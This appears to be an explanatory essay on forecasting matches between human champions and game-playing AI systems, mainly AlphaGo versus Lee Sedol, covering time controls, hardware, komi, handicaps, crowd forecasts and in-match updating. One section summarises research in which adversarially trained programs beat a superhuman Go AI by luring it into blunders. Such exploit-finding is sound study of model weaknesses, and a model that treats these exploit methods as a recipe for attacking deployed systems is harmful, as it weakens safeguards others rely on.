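We can't tell from this record whether the right ratio is 2. We would also need to know how often developers tested a program and decided not to issue a challenge, which they rarely announce. A forecaster who knows almost nothing about the program could instead use the record as the starting forecast. Raising that forecast because of the challenge would then be a mistake, since every machine in the record had also entered a public contest.

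### Time limits, hardware and rules

A rating applies to the conditions in which the player earned it. In October 2015, Fan Hui and AlphaGo played five official games, in which each side had an hour followed by three extra periods of 30 seconds, and five unofficial games with just the 30-second periods. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo won the slower official games 5–0 but the faster unofficial ones only 3–2.

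If the time limit made no difference, there would still be a 22% chance that both of Fan's wins came in the fast games, so this is only weak evidence that slow games suited AlphaGo. The match against Lee was slower still, with two hours each. The rating of 3,140 came mainly from games against other programs at five seconds a move, so it may have understated AlphaGo's strength in a long game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) notes that Go programs seem to gain a roughly constant number of rating points each time their thinking time doubles, but that humans probably don't.

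Hardware also affects strength. The October version was rated 3,140 on many machines and 2,890 on a single machine, so a forecaster who didn't know which setup would play could be wrong by 250 points before considering any improvement in the program.

A small rule can affect how well a program plays. In Go, the second player receives compensation points, called komi. AlphaGo's network for evaluating positions had trained specifically for a komi of 7.5, which was also the komi in the match against Lee. A different komi could have made its evaluations less accurate, whereas a professional would have adjusted easily.

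Handicaps change the odds far more. Silver and colleagues gave other programs four handicap stones, worth three free moves under the rules used. This raised the program Crazy Stone's rating by about 600 points. The ratings then predicted that single-machine AlphaGo would win 89% of its handicap games against Crazy Stone, but it won 77%. Against Zen, the ratings predicted 94% and AlphaGo won 86%. Ratings that summarize many kinds of games can therefore be noticeably wrong about a particular pairing.

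Restricted rules pose the same problem in video games. OpenAI Five won its exhibition match under easier rules than it faced at The International, and AlphaStar won its ten games before it had to divide its attention as a human does. A forecaster should give earlier results less weight when the new rules remove something that helped the machine.

### Access to games and hidden weaknesses

A player prepares better with more of the opponent's games to study. Kierulf pointed out that nobody had published Fan's two wins, so Lee couldn't examine the only known games in which a professional had beaten AlphaGo. Kierulf also noted that the October version had no library of openings. An opponent could have tried to repeat an opening that AlphaGo misplayed, unless DeepMind added a library or changed the program between games.

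If either side learns during a match, the games are no longer independent. A human who discovers a flaw in the machine has a better chance in every remaining game, and so does a machine whose developers fix one.

Looking for flaws can also backfire. A forum member in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* quoted Kasparov, who said he could not resist targeting Deep Blue's weaknesses instead of playing normally. Kasparov warned that players who try to trick a computer can make dubious moves, which stronger machines exploit.

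But even very strong machines can have flaws that ordinary opponents never find. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs that played Go poorly but were trained to beat a leading Go program by luring it into blunders. Amateur players learned the same kind of trick without a computer's help. By one estimate in the paper, the program under attack was slightly stronger than Lee Sedol. The paper presents this estimate with caution because it links ratings through several versions of AlphaGo and assumes that Lee would have only a second to think.

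An amateur who knows the trick can beat the program repeatedly, but Elo ratings can't represent this because they give each player a single number. If the program is stronger than Lee and Lee is far stronger than the amateur, the ratings imply that the program should almost never lose to the amateur.

The forecaster can treat the possibility that the human finds a serious flaw in the machine as a separate case. Suppose the ratings give the machine a 93% chance of winning, but there is a 15% chance that the human will find such a flaw, in which case the machine would win only 10% of the time. The forecast becomes 0.85 × 93% + 0.15 × 10%, or about 81%.

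The human's chance of finding a flaw depends mostly on how much they can play against the machine. The attacking programs could play their target as often as they needed, while Lee had only five games. A champion who can practise against the machine for months is more likely to beat it than the same champion facing it for the first time.

### Adding the crowd forecast

One forecaster in early 2016 started from ratings of 3,140 for AlphaGo and 3,515 for Lee Sedol. An online calculator gave AlphaGo a 10% chance of winning a single game, which he used as its chance of winning the match. He raised this to 15% for AlphaGo's likely improvement, then to 25% because a crowd forecast was 55% and he thought the crowd was probably smarter than he was.

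He was right to use the crowd, but he gave it only a quarter of the weight. Weighting 15% and 55% equally would have given 35%. Equal weights are a sensible default for a forecaster with no record of beating crowds. The crowd should get more weight when many people have given probabilities recently, and less when the forecaster has found relevant evidence that most of them seem to have missed.

For AlphaGo, the middle projection and the challenge together gave a 50% chance of winning. Averaging that with the Good Judgment Open crowd's 65% just before the match gives 57.5%, for a Brier score of 0.18. The crowd's forecast alone scored better, at 0.12, but nobody could have known beforehand that it would.

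The crowd's forecast should come last in the calculation, since its members already knew about the challenge and many had seen the ratings. Raising the combined forecast again because DeepMind seemed confident would count that confidence twice.

### New facts before the match

Public games by the current version are the most useful news, especially games against strong humans under the match rules. A forecaster should also revise the forecast after a credible report of private tests, or if the developers announce new hardware, a major redesign or a change in the time limits. The value of a report on private tests depends on whether the developers would also have reported bad results.

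The forecast should change very little when another professional gives an opinion of the old games after several others have reviewed them, or when a champion publicly predicts an easy win. News that the champion is ill or has started practising against a similar program is much more relevant.

### Updating during the match

Each game adds to the match score and gives evidence about the two sides' strength. The table starts from even odds. In one column the sides are known to be equally strong, and in the other the rating difference has an error of ±250.

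| Score | Machine's chance of winning the match, strengths known to be equal | Rating difference uncertain by ±250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1–0 | 69% | 78% |
| 2–0 | 88% | 94% |

When strength is uncertain, a win raises the forecast by more, because it also suggests that the machine is better than expected.

After Lee had lost the first two games, the Metaculus crowd put his chance of winning at least one of the last three at 25%. The same calculation gives about 56% if it starts from even odds and an error of ±250, and about 46% if it starts from a two-in-three chance for AlphaGo, which is close to the forecasting sites' figure. The score alone did not justify a number as low as the crowd's, but the crowd had also seen how AlphaGo won those games, which could justify a lower one.

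How a side loses can matter more than the score. After a close loss, the machine's estimated chance of winning the remaining games should fall by about as much as the ratings imply, but it should fall much further if the machine lost because of a flaw the human can exploit again, unless the developers can fix it in time. Kasparov won the last two games of the 1996 match after finding weaknesses of this kind in Deep Blue.
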